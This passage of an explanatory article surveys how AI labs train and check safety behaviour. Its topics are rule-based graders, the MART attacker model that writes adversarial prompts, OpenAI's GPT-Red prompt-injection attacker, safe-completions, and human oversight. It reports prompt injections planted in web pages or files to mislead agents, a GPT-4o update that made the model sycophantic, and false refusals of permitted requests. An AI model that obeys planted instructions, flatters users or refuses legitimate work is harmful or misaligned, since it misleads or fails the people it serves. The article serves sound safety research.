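The rule-based method appears to need far less human labeling. Its grader depends on a gold set of 518 answers, and when the researchers cut the human safety data to the same number, the resulting model did worse on both measures. However, people who knew the policy well checked each gold answer against many statements, which comes to about 7,600 yes-or-no judgments if they labeled only the statements relevant to each type of response.

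Combining written rules with human labels may be the most useful option. In an experiment with smaller models, adding the rules to the reward model trained on human labels reduced false refusals by 16 percentage points, while the share of answers without disallowed content fell only from 99.3% to 96.2%.

### The labels the method still needs

The grader's own accuracy needs checking, and it depends heavily on the grader's size. On the gold set, a grader about the size of GPT-4 judged 93.6% of statements correctly, compared with 74.8% for a medium-sized one and 43.8% for the smallest, which is worse than guessing. The largest grader was 97% accurate at recognizing disallowed content but only 83% accurate at judging whether an answer fully complied. These figures may be slightly too high because the researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on the same set.

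The method also depends on identifying which kind of response each prompt needs. An automatic classifier did this, and human labels agreed with it on 96% of the prompts it marked for a soft refusal, 90% of those for a hard refusal and 85% of those for compliance. A mistake here is serious because even an accurate grader will then reward the wrong behavior. On about one in seven of the prompts marked for compliance, the rules rewarded the model for answering a request that people had put in another group.

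Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits behavior that is easy to describe and judge, and would be harder to apply to something like essay quality. They also warn that handing safety feedback to models reduces human supervision and could magnify the models' biases. They recommend measuring those biases and suggest using human data alongside the rules.

### MART: a model that writes the attacks

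Meta had already tried automating a different part of the process. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) kept the rounds and the reward models from Llama 2 but had a model write the adversarial prompts. It started with about 2,400 human-written prompts, some of them reserved for testing, and a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had little safety training.

In each round, an attacker model wrote a prompt similar to one that had worked before. The target model answered it, and the two reward models scored the answer for safety and helpfulness. If the safety score was low, the prompt went into the attacker's training data. If both scores were high, the answer went into the target model's training data. The helpfulness threshold excluded curt refusals. When a prompt asked for a tweet calling someone a drug user because they lived in San Francisco, the model called this a harmful stereotype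 and declined. The answer scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers left it out.

By the last round, too few new answers qualified, so the researchers added rejection sampling. They drew several answers per prompt and, if more than one passed both thresholds, picked one at random instead of the highest-scoring one.

The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model considered violations.

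| Source of the test prompts | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, using Meta's categories | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming data | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker model | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

In the second round, the attacker succeeded slightly more often, even though the target was getting safer on the other prompts. After that, the attacker fell behind the target. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because so few attacks worked that it was hard to collect enough training data, and they suggested human red-teaming to make further progress.

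The same reward model selected the training answers and measured the violations. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the first set of prompts, with violations falling from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model may miss many violations in generally careful answers and flag too many in careless ones. This explanation is more likely than overoptimization because people also found about twice as many violations as the reward model did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Ge and colleagues had not trained.

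MART still needs people. Their comparisons trained both reward models, and their prompts gave the attacker its starting points. Because the attacker writes variations on successful prompts, it is unlikely to find a kind of harm missing from the starting prompts. The helpfulness tests used ordinary prompts instead of borderline ones, so they provide little evidence about false refusals.

OpenAI now uses a much larger version of this idea. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that trains against a group of defender models, so both sides have to keep improving. The attacker specializes in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as web pages or files to mislead an AI agent. In a test against an older model, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 and says it will continue human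 and outside red-teaming. Successful prompt injections are easier to verify than harmful advice, because a program can check whether the agent sent the wrong file.

### Where laboratories use people now

By August 2025, OpenAI had changed its standard for refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the approach used for GPT-5. The older policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user wanted advice or instructions, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves operate is therefore now acceptable.

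The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose dangerous instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Helpfulness can't make up for a safety score of zero, as it could when OpenAI added the two rewards and gave the rules too little weight.

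In the evaluation, a bare refusal gets the lowest helpfulness grade, although a year earlier it had been OpenAI's ideal answer to a criminal request. Human rankings made under the old rules would now favor the wrong answers, and so would the old rule-based weights. But labels for individual statements would mostly still be correct, because an answer that contained an apology in 2024 still contains one. The developer can keep those labels and change only each statement's weight. This is probably the strongest practical argument for describing answers separately from judging them.

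Yuan and colleagues use models for much of the work. A model wrote answers with the policy in its prompt, a judge model filtered out the unsafe ones, and the remaining answers became part of GPT-5's training data. Models also graded the main evaluation. In the published method, Yuan and colleagues explain what the two reward scores measure but don't specify how much human labeling went into them.

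Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In an experiment that changed only the safety training, they rated 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with the old one. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. The automatic graders also rated the new model better.

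OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports the rate of safe completions as its main safety measure on difficult prompts. It describes training models to follow written policies and testing them on challenging requests from real use and human red-teamers. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Written rules may reduce the cost of relabeling, but a developer still has to test new and old models under the same rules to compare them.

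Anthropic still collects human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company uses crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but does not state how many of the preferences concern safety. Anthropic also uses the later stages of training to steer the model toward the values in a written constitution. To look for problems during reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.8 summarized about 1.5 million training episodes. Various Claude models read roughly 400 of the episodes in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims.

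Both Anthropic and OpenAI still have people attack models and check their behavior. Anthropic reports using human preferences to improve its models, while OpenAI's clearest recent example of human safety comparisons comes from evaluation. NVIDIA goes further and uses no human comparisons for Nemotron 3 Nano's safety pairs.

### The case for keeping people in the loop

A rule covers only what its writers thought of. None of OpenAI's 21 statements is about whether an answer leaves out a danger. In the earlier example about skipping insulin, the warm answer that never mentions the risk of death could count as fully compliant and free of disallowed content. An annotator who knows about diabetes could catch the omission, and the developer could then add a rule for it.

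Correcting one mistake can also introduce another. Some annotators had favored giving every user a US hotline, whereas Mu and colleagues' rules for soft refusals prefer answers that provide no resources. For a user who has just said they live in Chicago, an answer with the US hotline would be better than one with no resources.

Having a model write more rules doesn't necessarily help when both answers are unsafe. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 write 400 rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair, a second model picked five rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differed most. The resulting reward model had the top safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. But if both answers break a rule equally badly, the second model will tend not to pick that rule, because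 the answers don't differ on it. One of the two unsafe answers then becomes the chosen answer, as in an ordinary human comparison.

Graders also need auditing because a single grader may make the same mistake every time it sees a certain kind of answer, and reinforcement learning will then favor that kind of answer. A reward model, by contrast, can average out individual annotators' mistakes. GPT-4 matched the Peking University researchers' labels slightly better than human annotators did, but AI annotators also disagree with one another, so the choice of grader affects the result.

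A fixed gold set can't show whether a grader is still reliable after the model it grades is updated. OpenAI had models write its gold answers to show faults that the researchers already knew about, and a newly trained model may develop others. People would have to do another round of safety labeling on a fresh sample of answers after each update, though this would be much less work than ranking thousands of pairs.

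Even accurate grades can train the wrong behavior if the developer combines them badly. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree with users), which violated OpenAI's written specification. According to *SpecEval* (2025), OpenAI attributed this to poor weighting of its feedback signals.

Reviewers who haven't seen the policy, like those in Yuan and colleagues' study, can reveal harms that neither the rules nor the grader covers. The most useful answers to investigate would be those where these reviewers disagree with the grader. However, Yuan and colleagues compare overall results, which can hide such disagreements because two judges can each call 10% of answers unsafe without flagging any of the same answers.
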